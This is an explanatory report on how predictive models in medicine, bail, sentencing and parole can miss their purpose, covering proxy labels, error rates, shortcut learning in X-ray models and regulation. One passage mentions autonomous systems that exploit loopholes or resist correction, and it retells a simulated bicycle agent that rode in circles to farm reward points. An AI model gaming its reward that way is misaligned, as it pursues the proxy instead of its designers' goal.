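# Machine-learning systems in medical diagnosis, sentencing and parole: how they can miss their purpose, and what researchers say about it

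## What the models predict, and what misalignment means here

Predictive models in medicine and criminal justice are statistical programs that use records of past cases to estimate, for example, how likely a person is to have a tumour, develop sepsis, miss a court date or commit a crime after leaving prison. Hospitals use them to read scans and to warn staff that a patient is getting worse. Courts, prisons and parole boards use them to help decide whom to hold and whom to release. The output is usually a risk score, a number or grade that a doctor, judge or board member sees before deciding.

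Some of these models are large neural networks. Others are a handful of weighted questions, and people still argue over whether those count as artificial intelligence. *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice* (Warren, Ballard and Anderson, 2026), a report by the research institute RAND, counts a tool if it uses a statistical or machine-learning model to infer the chance of a future outcome from past data, but not if it only applies fixed rules. That definition seems right, because a six-question score can learn the wrong thing just as a neural network can. It also makes the subject nearly a century old. Ernest Burgess's study of what determines success or failure on parole, which *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025) cites, went to the chairman of the Illinois parole board in 1928.

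### From past cases to a decision

A hospital might want a model that gives early warning of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The developers start with past patients' records, including temperature, blood pressure, laboratory results and age. For each patient they also need a label, the recorded outcome that the model will learn to predict. Nobody can go back and check who truly had sepsis, so the developers base the label on something in the record, perhaps a diagnosis code or a set of laboratory criteria.

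Next, a program trains the model by repeatedly predicting the label for past patients, comparing each prediction with the record, and adjusting the model's internal weights to reduce the error. The developers keep some patients' records out of training and test the finished model on them, since a model can do well on its training cases by memorising them. On the ward, the model turns a new patient's readings into a score, and the software sends an alert if the score is above a threshold that someone has to choose. A nurse or doctor then examines the patient, if they have time, and decides whether to order antibiotics.

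A parole score has the same parts. Researchers collect facts about people who left prison some years ago, such as the typical inputs Warren and colleagues list: prior arrests, charges, convictions, age and history under supervision. The label might be a new arrest within three years of release. Training produces a formula that scores each prisoner who comes up for parole, and cut-offs turn the score into "low", "medium" or "high". The board reads that word along with the rest of the file and votes. The National Institute of Corrections' *Risk Assessment in Parole Decision-Making* explains that such instruments predict an outcome from a person's similarity to a sample population, and that researchers test them on groups resembling the sample. A "high" rating therefore describes people whose records resemble this prisoner's, and it doesn't reflect anything the records leave out, such as a job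 offer or a sick parent.

In both examples, the model makes its prediction well before anyone is affected. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that developers should treat prediction, decision and outcome as one chain, because models that predict well sometimes fail to improve health or justice once an institution adopts them.

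### Bail, sentencing and parole

These three decisions differ in who decides, when, and on what question, but people often quote evidence about one as if it held for the others. Even Liu and colleagues, who know the field well, at one point describe tools for release before trial as informing "sentencing decisions".

Bail comes soon after arrest, when a judge or court commissioner decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Liu and colleagues list the options as release without conditions, release with conditions such as supervision, money bail, or detention, though the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Pretrial* page notes that some jurisdictions offer only release or detention. The law presumes the defendant innocent, so the decision should not be a punishment. *Risk and Needs Assessments*, a guide for public defenders from the National Legal Aid & Defender Association,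 states the pretrial question as how likely a person is to fail to appear in court or commit an offence while released. *Pretrial Risk Assessment Explained* (Hamer, 2019) reports that judges and commissioners in Wisconsin stress that the score is one piece of information among several.

After a conviction, a judge decides on a punishment based on how serious the crime was, how much the offender is to blame, and what the offender may do next. A risk score bears only on the last of these. According to NLADA, a presentence assessment addresses how likely the offender is to reoffend or violate the conditions of supervision, and courts may rely on it when they choose between prison and an alternative.

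Parole comes later still, often after years in prison. Usually a board decides whether the prisoner may serve the rest of the sentence outside. Parole also refers to supervision after release, and parole departments use scores to set its level, including home confinement and electronic monitoring, as the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *What Is Risk Assessment* page describes. A mistaken "high" score given to a board can keep someone in prison for years, while one given to a supervising officer may lead to an ankle monitor.

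A study in which a pretrial score helped judges jail fewer people gives little reason to expect the same result from a parole board. Pretrial scores assess people who have just been arrested, while parole boards consider people who may have served ten years, and the predictions cover different periods. Missing a court date, one of the outcomes pretrial scores predict, has no close counterpart after a prison term. The literature describes COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, in bail, sentencing and prison placement, so a product's name alone doesn't identify the decision being studied.

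### Counting the errors

Suppose a model screens 1,000 people, of whom 100 have the condition. It flags 150 people and is right about 80 of them.

| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 70 | 150 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 830 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The base rate, the share of the group with the condition, is 10 percent. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the model flags (80 of 100, or 80 percent). The false negative rate is the share the model misses (20 percent). The false positive rate is the share of people without the condition whom the model flags (70 of 900, or 7.8 percent). Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition (80 of 150, or 53 percent).

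Those last two figures are based on the same 70 mistakes. A vendor can truthfully advertise a false positive rate below 8 percent while nearly half of the model's alarms are false. Overall accuracy is a worse guide. The model is right about 910 people in 1,000, or 91 percent, but a model that flagged nobody would be right about 90 percent.

Positive predictive value also depends heavily on the base rate. If the same model is used where only 10 people in 1,000 have the condition, and its sensitivity and false positive rate stay the same, it flags 8 people correctly and about 77 wrongly. Its positive predictive value drops from 53 percent to about 9 percent.

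Lowering the threshold catches more true cases but adds false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. Statistics alone cannot determine the right threshold, because it depends on how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one missed case, and people disagree about that. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) gives the example of predictive policing, where police may care most about not missing anyone dangerous, while residents may care most about not being wrongly labeled "high-risk".

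Two further measures describe the scores before anyone picks a threshold. A model is well calibrated if its scores match the observed frequencies, so that about 30 percent of the people it gives a 30 percent risk turn out to have the outcome. AUC ("area under the curve") is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. A model can be well calibrated but rank people poorly, or the reverse. In the example above, a model that gave all 1,000 people a 10 percent risk would be perfectly calibrated but have an AUC of 0.5. Halving every score of a well-calibrated model would leave its AUC unchanged, because the ranking would stay the same, but the scores would be too low.

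For all these measures, a prediction counts as correct if it matches the label. If the label is an arrest, "has the condition" in the table means "police arrested this person again". Even if every prediction matched the label, the table would not show how well the model predicts crime.

### Where the gap opens

In this report, misalignment means a gap between an institution's purpose for a model and either what the model learned to predict or what its output brings about. Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, come closest to this usage. They start from validity, social scientists' term for whether a measure captures what its designer meant to measure, and sort the failures of predictive models into misalignment of the target, the input attributes and the population. Those categories concern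 the model and its data, but the definition here also has to cover what people do with the output. A hospital buys a sepsis alarm so that fewer patients die, for example, and that also depends on how staff respond to the alarm. The gap can therefore open at four points: the label, the training data, the move to a new place or use, and the people who act on the score.

A parole board cares about crime, but the available records are of arrests. Victims in the United States reported only 41.5 percent of violent crimes and 31.8 percent of property crimes to the police in 2022, according to figures cited in the US Department of Justice's 2024 report on AI and criminal justice, so many offences have little chance of leading to an arrest. Arrests also reflect where police patrol and whom they stop, and Coston and colleagues point to racial disparities in arrests even for crimes that different groups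 commit at similar rates. Medicine also uses proxy labels, which are outcomes that stand in for something nobody can measure directly. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) lists, for eight systems, what the developer means to predict, what the model actually predicts, and what the institution then decides. One of the eight, ImpactPro, picks patients for a high-risk health programme. It is meant to predict medical risk, but its label is healthcare cost, which is low for a sick person who cannot get to a doctor. Even a diagnosis is a proxy for having a condition, and Suresh and Guttag note that it is skewed where doctors more often miss the condition in women.

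The training data can mislead even when the label is good. A court learns whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if it releases that defendant, so the records lack this outcome for the people judges thought most dangerous. Statisticians call these selective labels. Medical records have a similar gap when only patients who seemed ill enough were tested further. Past decisions also affect the outcomes that are recorded. One pneumonia model learned to rate asthma patients as low-risk because hospitals had treated them so intensively. A model may also rely on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data for a reason unrelated to the task.

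A model that fits the place it was built for can fit poorly elsewhere. The Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial tool, was built from 1.5 million cases from 300 US jurisdictions. Wang and colleagues report that in some places that use it, the base rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of the rate in those data. As in the worked table, the lower base rate matters: thresholds that were sensible for the original cases lead courts to detain too many people. Using a model for a new purpose can do as much damage. Suresh and Guttag describe "off-label" uses of risk tools, where courts use a score that estimates the likelihood of a future crime to help set the length of a sentence.

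The people who use a score may follow it when other evidence should have changed their minds, a tendency known as automation bias, or they may disregard it. *Judging Risk*, a law review article by Brandon Garrett and John Monahan on how judges use risk assessment, starts from the observation that decision-makers often fail to use these tools consistently. Even a sound prediction can lead to a harmful decision. Someone likely to miss a court date might need a text message and bus fare, but a court can't tell from the score whether to provide those or jail the person. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that higher bail, which a court may set because a tool predicts reoffending, can make reoffending more likely. The prediction then helps cause the reoffending and appears correct in the records.

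Coston and colleagues observe that models are trained on past cases and used on future ones, so the two populations never match exactly. An institution needs to know how large the mismatch is and whom it harms.

### What the word does not cover

Misalignment overlaps with bias but is not the same thing. Bias in this literature usually means that a model treats or serves some groups worse than others. A cost label could misstate medical need to the same degree in every group, which would make the model misaligned but, in that sense, unbiased. Suresh and Guttag argue that the term "biased data" covers too many different faults to help anyone fix them. In their hypothetical example, an engineer's smile detector misses more women's smiles than men's, and adding pictures of women improves it. Her colleague's model rates female job candidates too low, but adding data on women changes nothing because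 the fault is in his label. He used ratings by human assessors, and the ratings in the added data have the same slant.

Inaccuracy is also different from misalignment. A sepsis model that is trained to predict the right outcome but is often wrong may need better measurements or data from more patients. Suresh and Guttag note that random measurement errors average out given enough data, whereas errors that run in one direction for some people do not. A misaligned model may predict its label very accurately, and then further training only makes it better at the wrong task. The distinction isn't sharp, because a model that loses accuracy in a new hospital is also misaligned with the purpose for which that hospital bought it.

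A system can be misaligned in this sense without having aims of its own. Much writing on AI alignment concerns autonomous systems that pursue goals, find loopholes in their instructions or resist correction. A parole model only converts a prisoner's record into a score, without planning what the board will do with it. The people who chose the label, set the threshold and bought the product are responsible for the mismatch between the score and its purpose.

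The writer Brian Christian did more than most to group both kinds of system under one heading, "the alignment problem". Christian (2020), *The Alignment Problem*, takes its title from researchers' name for what happens when systems that we try to teach do not do what we want or expect. Christian's summary of the book ranges from bail and parole algorithms, and medical tests that a human may never see, to "potentially existential risks". The book draws on four years of research and about a hundred interviews, according to Polhemus (2020), *Brown CS Alum Brian Christian's Third Book Addresses Machine Learning*. In a podcast interview with Wiblin and Harris (2021), *Brian Christian on the alignment problem*, Christian called the six-parameter classifiers behind parole recommendations and language models with 100 billion parameters "the same project". It helped that the news organisation ProPublica's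 report on COMPAS and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early research agenda for the technical field, both came out in the summer of 2016.

Christian tells a story in the interview that shows what the two have in common. In the 1990s, Danish researchers trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a destination and gave it points for progress towards the goal. It learned to ride in circles, because it earned points whenever it moved closer and lost none when it moved away. The points were a proxy for arrival, much as arrests are a proxy for crime. But the program learned to circle by trying out actions and repeating those that earned points, whereas a parole classifier takes no actions. About half of the people to whom Christian put the idea of a single project disagreed with it, and researchers still dispute whether failures of this kind belong to AI alignment.

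## Records and surveys of use: which decisions are delegated, and how far

An institution can delegate very little of a decision or nearly all of it, depending on what its staff may do with a model's output. The model may give advice that a doctor or judge weighs with everything else, sort cases so that staff look at some people first, or produce a score that settles whether someone qualifies for a treatment or an earlier release. Few official inventories arrange systems by how much is delegated. The Ministry of Justice's *AI Action Plan Explorer*, which covers courts, prisons and probation in England and Wales, lists a chatbot that answers questions about probation appointments alongside a tool that estimates how violent a prisoner will be.

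### Advice to doctors, and the software that escapes review

In the American Medical Association's survey for 2024, 66 percent of US physicians used some kind of AI at work, up from 38 percent in 2023. Much of this use was for paperwork. Only 12 percent used AI to help with diagnosis, while more used it for billing codes, visit notes and discharge instructions.

Doctors also ask general-purpose chatbots clinical questions, though the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not review the chatbots for that purpose. Under US law, whether software counts as a medical device depends on the use its maker intends. So a company that sells a general-purpose chatbot without claiming that it diagnoses disease does not need clearance, even if a doctor types in a patient's symptoms.

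Another exemption covers software made for clinicians. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software is not a device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart trace. It must work from ordinary medical information, and it must give its recommendations to a health professional. The professional must be able to check the basis of each recommendation rather than rely mainly on the software.

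Congress in effect treated the doctor as the safeguard. That reasoning is weakest for alarms that leave the doctor no time to check them. The FDA's 2022 guidance kept time-critical alarms under review, along with scores for the risk of a specific disease. In January 2026 the agency relaxed its guidance, including for software that offers a single recommendation when only one makes clinical sense. Practice had already been looser than the guidance. For example, Epic, the largest US supplier of electronic health records, provided its sepsis model to hundreds of hospitals without FDA clearance.

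Software that reads images can't use the exemption, which helps explain why radiology dominates the FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices. The list passed 1,200 entries in mid-2025, with about three-quarters in radiology and cardiology a distant second. Most of these products reached the market because their makers showed that they were substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, a route that seldom requires a trial on patients. An entry means that a company may sell the product. The list doesn't show how many hospitals bought it or use it, and it leaves out exempt software.

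### Advice to judges and parole boards

Courts and prisons have taken statistical advice for much longer. For his 1928 study, Burgess examined the records of about 3,000 men paroled in Illinois and picked out 21 facts that seemed to be linked to success or failure on parole. Each man got one point for every fact in his favour, which a clerk could add up, and a table gave the failure rate for each range of points.

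Later researchers kept the method but changed the weights. Ugwudike, in *Sentencing and risk assessment algorithms*, traces the development from Burgess to tools based on logistic regression, which spread through the UK and other countries from the 1990s. Logistic regression finds the weights that best fit past outcomes. Some newer tools use more advanced machine learning, which can handle more variables. Ugwudike writes that in the UK, the US and Canada, the scores appear in the reports that courts consult before passing sentence.

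In England and Wales, the main source of such scores is the Offender Assessment System (OASys), which the prison and probation services introduced between 2001 and 2005. *UK*, a report by the campaign group Statewatch, cites freedom-of-information figures showing 9,420 completed assessments in the week of 6 to 12 January 2025. Statewatch's headline presents this as more than 1,300 people a day, but the figure counts assessments, and staff may assess the same person several times during a sentence. The results inform decisions on bail, sentencing, prison type, access to rehabilitation programmes and parole.

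A prison or probation officer does most of the work in an OASys assessment, gathering information under twelve headings, including accommodation, drugs, relationships and attitudes. One formula, the Offender Group Reconviction Scale, uses almost none of this information. It calculates the percentage chance of proven reoffending within one and two years from gender, age at the current conviction and at the first sanction, the number of previous sanctions and the type of offence. Two other formulas, for general and for violent reoffending, combine that percentage with the officer's ratings of things like temper control and employability, so an officer's opinion can affect a number that looks purely statistical.

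Statewatch calls OASys machine learning and says it adapts how it works to the data it receives. That seems misleading. Philip Howard, who heads risk assessment data science at the ministry, has explained that the developers linked prison and probation records to the Police National Computer and tracked who reoffended. This is training in the ordinary sense, but the resulting formulas fit in a spreadsheet and don't change when an officer completes another assessment. The Prison Reform Trust (2025), a penal reform charity, describes OASys better in its evidence to a parliamentary committee, calling it a structured professional judgement tool that incorporates some algorithmic instruments. The formulas still count as AI under the definition that Warren and colleagues use, because the developers fitted them to past data.

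The Ministry of Justice told Computer Weekly, for its article *UK MoJ crime prediction algorithms raise serious concerns*, that OASys contains five risk predictors, that the ministry revalidates them, and that practitioners verify the information they enter. The article also covers a project to predict homicide, but the ministry describes it as research only, so it should not be counted among the tools in use. A successor to OASys is being introduced in parts. The UK government's progress page *Prisons and probation* records the national launch of the sentence-planning part in April 2026.

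New York's parole board receives COMPAS scores as advice, but since 2017 state regulations have required it to name the scale it departed from and give a reason specific to the person when it denies release against the scores. Catalonia's prisons have used RisCanvi since 2009. Staff fill in a checklist of up to 43 items, usually every six months, and the program rates the risk of several outcomes, including violent reoffending and violence inside prison, as low, medium or high. Staff may change the rating before it goes into the file that informs decisions on leave and parole.

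### Sorting patients and prisoners

Many of the programs on the FDA's list sort cases for clinicians to review. One type reads brain scans as they leave the scanner and messages a stroke specialist if it finds a likely blocked artery. The specialist still makes the diagnosis but sees some patients sooner than others. Some breast-screening services use a software score to decide whether one radiologist or two will read a mammogram. On hospital wards, alarms for sepsis and general deterioration flag patients who may need attention first. In the American Hospital Association's survey for 2023, about 65 percent of US hospitals used predictive models, most often to forecast how inpatients would fare.

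Using a model to sort patients delegates more than it seems to. A nurse who answers an alarm examines the patient and can overrule the model within minutes. But a patient who triggers no alarm may get no extra look, in which case nobody has reviewed the model's decision about how much attention that patient needs.

The Violence in Prisons Estimator, which every prison in England and Wales has had since 2019, estimates how many violent incidents a prisoner will be involved in over the next year. It uses the prisoner's age, time in custody and past violence there. The Ministry of Justice presents it as a way to direct staff time, and reports that officers use it to choose prisoners for support and wellbeing sessions. According to a UK government press release, officers can also use it to move prisoners before violence escalates.

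The estimate that staff use when offering wellbeing sessions also goes into the Digital Categorisation Service, a program that recommends a security category for each new prisoner. A member of staff confirms or overrides the recommendation. The estimate therefore affects how securely prisoners are held and how soon they can move to a more open prison. According to the Prison Reform Trust, about 2,000 people use the estimator each month, and it supports around 50,000 first categorisations and 83,000 recategorisations a year.

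Michigan's corrections department has announced a pilot of a classification system that it developed with the non-profit Recidiviz. The pilot will begin at selected men's prisons on 1 December 2026. Cartwright (2026), in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior*, reports that the state now reviews prisoners' security levels using data it collects at set intervals, and that the new system will use continuously updated records. The level affects how freely a prisoner can move and whether they can take vocational or college courses. The state gives rising violence as its reason. Assaults on US prison staff rose by 77 percent between 2019 and 2024.

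The department expects its predictions of violence to become about 30 percent more accurate, but has not explained how it arrived at that figure. The claim is vague. If it referred to positive predictive value, the share of flagged prisoners who turn out to be violent, a rise from 10 to 13 percent would satisfy it, and 87 of every 100 prisoners flagged would still not be violent. The department does not call the tool AI in its announcement, although Recidiviz describes its wider platform that way. The department also has not said which facts about a prisoner go into the assessment, or whether staff can override the result.

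### Scores that settle eligibility

The clearest medical example of a delegated decision is IDx-DR, a screening program for diabetic eye disease that the FDA authorised in 2018. A technician in an ordinary clinic photographs the patient's retinas, and the program returns a result without a doctor reading the images. Patients with a positive result see an eye specialist, who can correct a false alarm. The clinic tells patients with a negative result to come back in a year, so the program's result stands until then.

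The US federal prison system uses a score in much the same way. Under the First Step Act of 2018, prisoners who complete programmes earn time credits towards an earlier move to home confinement, a halfway house or supervised release. A risk score called PATTERN, which adds up points for age, criminal history, conduct in prison and completed programmes, determines who can use the credits. People with a minimum or low rating can use them unless their offence excludes them. People with a medium or high rating still earn credits but can't use them unless a warden approves a petition. Louisiana has gone further and uses a score called TIGER to determine whether a prisoner may seek parole at all.

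| Tool | Decision it feeds | How it works | What is delegated |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASys predictors (England and Wales) | Sentencing, type of prison, parole | Fitted statistical formulas, some using an officer's ratings | Advice |
| COMPAS (New York) | Parole | Commercial statistical formula, not fully public | Advice; the board must explain a denial that departs from it |
| RisCanvi (Catalonia) | Prison leave, parole | Weighted checklist | Advice; staff can change the rating |
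| Violence in Prisons Estimator (England and Wales) | Staff attention, security category | Statistical model that the ministry calls AI-powered | Sorting |
| Michigan pilot | Security level | Undisclosed | Sorting, perhaps more |
| PATTERN (US federal prisons) | Use of time credits | Point scale with fitted weights | Eligibility, unless a warden makes an exception |

PATTERN is among the technically simplest tools in the table, yet it determines more than any of the others. Its score is a sum that a prisoner could check by hand. Lawmakers may find it easier to write a short point scale into a rule than a model nobody can inspect. If so, a count of "advanced AI" in prisons would leave out the tools to which people have delegated the most.

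### Clerical tools and early release in England and Wales

In autumn 2026, news coverage linked AI to Britain's early-release scheme. The tools the government describes do clerical work and do not predict anyone's risk. Changes in the law, chiefly the Sentencing Act 2026 (discussed in the Institute for Government's *How will the new prison early release scheme work?*), determine who leaves early. Prisons must then work out each person's release date from court papers. They released 262 people in error in the year to March 2025, up from 115 the year before, according to the Prisoners' Advice Service's *HMP Wandsworth to trial AI to stop early release errors* (2025). Under the proposals for Wandsworth, a London prison, AI would read paper documents, match names against aliases, merge datasets and calculate release dates.

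By April 2026 the UK government had introduced software that extracts key details from court warrant emails, so that they reach the right prison, and links records on a prisoner's digital profile. Its *Digital overhaul of prison system to drive down release errors* promised "smart inboxes" to route misdirected documents, and £4 million to automate sentence calculations. It also reported a 32 percent fall in recorded errors from the same period a year earlier. Prisons had also strengthened manual checks and gained a court helpline over the same months, so the fall can't be credited to AI alone.

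The October report, The National's *UK government early prisoner release scheme boosted by AI* (2026), probably concerns another clerical tool. It appeared on 14 October, the same day the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, published *Productivity improvement*, a case study of Justice Transcribe. This tool records and summarises meetings between probation officers and the people they supervise. More than 12,000 officers have it, and the ministry says it summarised over 1.5 million meetings between October 2025 and September 2026. Such a tool could support early release by giving officers more time for the people released.

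How much time it saves them is less certain. Scottish Legal News' *England* reported an estimate of 450,000 staff hours a year. The UK ministry's usage bulletin, *Justice transcribe report 2 june 2026* (2026), describes this as a modelled forecast based on assumptions about adoption and the minutes saved per meeting.

Clerical tools can still affect how long someone is locked up, because a wrong date can keep a person in prison too long or release them too soon. The ministry is also piloting software in courts to draft notes of the interviews behind pre-sentence reports, and an error in those notes could reach a judge. The Prison Reform Trust has found officers copying inaccurate information from one OASys report into the next until nobody can trace its source, and it warns that careless use of AI could speed this up. A mistaken summary might then raise a risk score even though the scoring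 formula worked as designed.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates both fields by use, and it applies to Catalonia but not to England or the United States. Since February 2025 it has banned AI that uses only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. Tools that support a human assessment based on objective facts linked to criminal activity remain lawful. The Act classes most of these tools as high-risk when the police or other authorities, including those that carry out criminal penalties, use them to assess reoffending. The high-risk class also includes any AI medical device that needs an outside body's approval under EU device law, and systems that triage emergency patients.

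Under the Act, providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, examine their training data for bias, keep technical documentation and logs, and design the system so that a person can oversee it. That person must be able to disregard or reverse the output, and the Act specifically warns against automation bias. Public bodies must also assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before using it.

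As passed, the Act started these duties in August 2026 for justice and August 2027 for medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 and August 2028 respectively. The original text gives public authorities until August 2030 to make high-risk systems already in service comply. It is debatable whether a checklist like RisCanvi counts as an AI system, since the Act excludes software that only carries out rules written by people.

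### Whether anyone follows the score

Usage figures show only that a score existed when someone made a decision. The 133,000 categorisation decisions that the violence estimator supports each year include cases where staff accepted the recommended category, overrode it, or would have chosen the same category without it. New York's rule produces a better record, because a board that denies parole against the scores has to write down why. But a board that agrees with the scores need not record whether they made any difference.

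According to Ministry of Justice figures for 2022 cited by Ugwudike, courts in England and Wales imposed immediate custody in 89 percent of cases where the pre-sentence report proposed it. This rate doesn't measure how much the risk scores influenced sentences, because the probation officer who made the proposal had also interviewed the defendant and read about the offence. When a judge sends an armed robber to prison as the report proposes, neither the judge nor the officer may have considered the score. To separate the score's influence from that of the facts everyone in court could see, researchers need similar cases that judges decided without it.

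## Tests on stored data: what diagnostic models learn

Researchers can test a diagnostic model without involving patients by running it on stored records or X-rays and comparing its output with what doctors recorded at the time. They then change something, such as the hospital that supplied the images, to see whether the output changes. Several models that scored well on their original test data relied on something other than signs of disease. In the best-known case, the researchers found the problem before any hospital used the model.

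### The pneumonia model and asthma

In the mid-1990s, a US project called Cost-Effective HealthCare tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home, which is cheaper and, for low-risk patients, safer. Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, according to Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*.

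The team was also training a less accurate program that produced written rules. One of its rules was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors believe asthma raises that risk, but those the researchers asked said the pattern in the records was probably real. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, explains how it could arise. People with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek help early. Hospital staff treat them as high-risk and often send them straight to intensive care. The treatment works so well that they die less often than other pneumonia patients. The model's inputs included asthma but not the intensive care, so it linked asthma directly to survival.

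If a hospital had used such a model to decide admissions, it could have sent a patient with asthma home because of a low score, without the treatment that had made the score low. The prediction was accurate only while patients with asthma kept receiving that treatment.

The researchers inferred that the neural network had learned the asthma rule, since it had trained on the same records and was better at finding patterns, but they never confirmed this. They could have corrected for asthma, but they could not know what else needed correcting. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received intensive treatment and so appeared to be at low risk. The team decided to go ahead only with models that people could read, such as logistic regression. That model had also learned to treat asthma as protective, but someone could change the asthma weight by hand.

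Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the datasets, which covers 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died. They used a model that adds up a separate risk curve for each of 46 facts about the patient, plus a few curves for pairs of facts. It was slightly more accurate than logistic regression (AUC 0.857 against 0.843), and a doctor could look at every curve. The model showed the asthma pattern again, along with two patterns that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk, perhaps for the same reason. The model also gave a lower risk to patients with no blood urea result, apparently because doctors don't order the test for people who look well. In effect, the model was relying on the doctors' own judgement, and it would lose that information if a hospital began testing everybody.

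Caruana points out that none of these patterns is wrong in itself. An insurer that wants to forecast deaths under present treatment should count asthma as lowering the risk. The same prediction is dangerous if a hospital uses it to decide who gets that treatment. Caruana also argues that developers can't solve the problem by deleting asthma from the data. The likely reason is that other facts, such as wheezing, would partly stand in for it. It is better to keep the variable, see how the model uses it, and correct the model.

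### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

An image network has no list of rules or curves to inspect, so researchers have to infer what it relies on. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Its AUC was 0.931 on new images from those two institutions and 0.815 on images from a third hospital network, in Indiana.

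In the training data, 34.2 percent of Mount Sinai's images were labeled positive for pneumonia, compared with only 1.2 percent of the NIH's, so any clue to the hospital was also a clue to the label. A rule that ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using the images, had an AUC of 0.861. Zech and colleagues trained a second network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9 percent of the images from each of the two. It used the metal tokens that technicians place in the picture to mark left or right, but most other parts of the image also indicated the hospital.

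This shows that a network could use the hospital as a shortcut, but not that the pneumonia model did. To test whether it did, the researchers built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5 percent of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
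|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When knowing the hospital did not help predict pneumonia, the model did about equally well everywhere. As the hospital became more predictive, the model did better on data from the hospitals where it was trained and tended to do worse on data from Indiana. This is strong evidence that the model used the hospital as a shortcut, because the researchers created the shortcut themselves and saw its effect grow as they strengthened it.

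Despite its drop from 0.931 to 0.815, the pooled model may well have been the best of the three in Indiana, where models trained at only one of the hospitals had AUCs of 0.725 and 0.756. The 0.931 was the misleading figure. All the Indiana results are rough, since only 39 of the 3,807 images there showed pneumonia.

Building a separate model for each hospital might not help. Mount Sinai's wards and its emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and a network could tell the two departments' images apart every time. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1 percent, against 32.8 percent in the emergency department). Zech and colleagues noticed the difference in equipment only when they looked through the images.

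### COVID-19 detectors

In 2020, developers rushing to build COVID-19 detectors often took their positive X-rays from one source and their negative ones from another. A model could then tell positive from negative images by any difference between the sources. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a detector using 408 positive images from scientific papers and websites and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. On images from Spain, the model lost half of its predictive performance.

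DeGrave and colleagues tested two innocent explanations for the gap. Simpler networks did no better, which counted against the idea that the original was too complex. The gap also remained when the researchers counted only cases in which a radiologist had seen signs of the disease, which suggested that it did not arise from Spanish patients testing positive without visible lung damage. The researchers then edited the images. When they swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose for the image that received the marker typical of positive cases. Swapping random patches of the same size had less effect. Shifting the collarbones to the top edge of the picture also raised the predicted odds, because patients in the two sources had stood or lain differently.

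The edits are persuasive because each changed something unrelated to infection. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the model's performance came from real signs of COVID-19. The final version of the study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021. The University of Washington's Allen School (2021) warned that such shortcuts could lead to diagnostic errors in clinics.

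*Evaluation of deep learning for COVID-19 diagnosis* (2021) describes a network that learned to separate COVID-19 X-rays from normal ones. When the normal images came from a new source, its sensitivity was 96 percent, but its specificity, the share of healthy people it correctly cleared, was zero. It had apparently learned what one collection of healthy X-rays looked like and treated everything else as COVID-19.

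The usual safeguard is to test a model at a hospital that supplied none of its training data. DeGrave and colleagues explain why a model can pass that test and still depend on a shortcut. Networks can recognise a patient's sex from a chest X-ray, both at the hospital where they were trained and at new ones. If more men than women have the disease in both places, a model that relies partly on sex will seem to detect the disease in both.

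More careful data collection removes some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes networks that each detect one irrelevant property, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate the COVID-19 images in a collection from the rest, the collection contains that shortcut. Both shortcuts appeared in COVIDx, a popular public collection assembled by computer scientists, but neither appeared in three collections curated by medical professionals. One of the three clean collections, BIMCV, comes from the Spanish source that DeGrave and colleagues had used for their positive cases. A model they trained on those images and on negative ones from an older collection in the same region also did badly elsewhere. The two findings are compatible, because a network that detects blur can't detect a difference in posture, and combining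 clean images with others can create a shortcut.

### Inferring race and missing illness

Networks can detect race as well as sex in an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. On chest X-rays the AUC ranged from 0.91 to 0.99, depending on the dataset. Radiologists do not know how to read race from such an image. The researchers tested the obvious explanations, but body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and the pattern of diseases with only 0.61. The networks could still predict race when the researchers filtered the images until people could no longer make out the anatomy.

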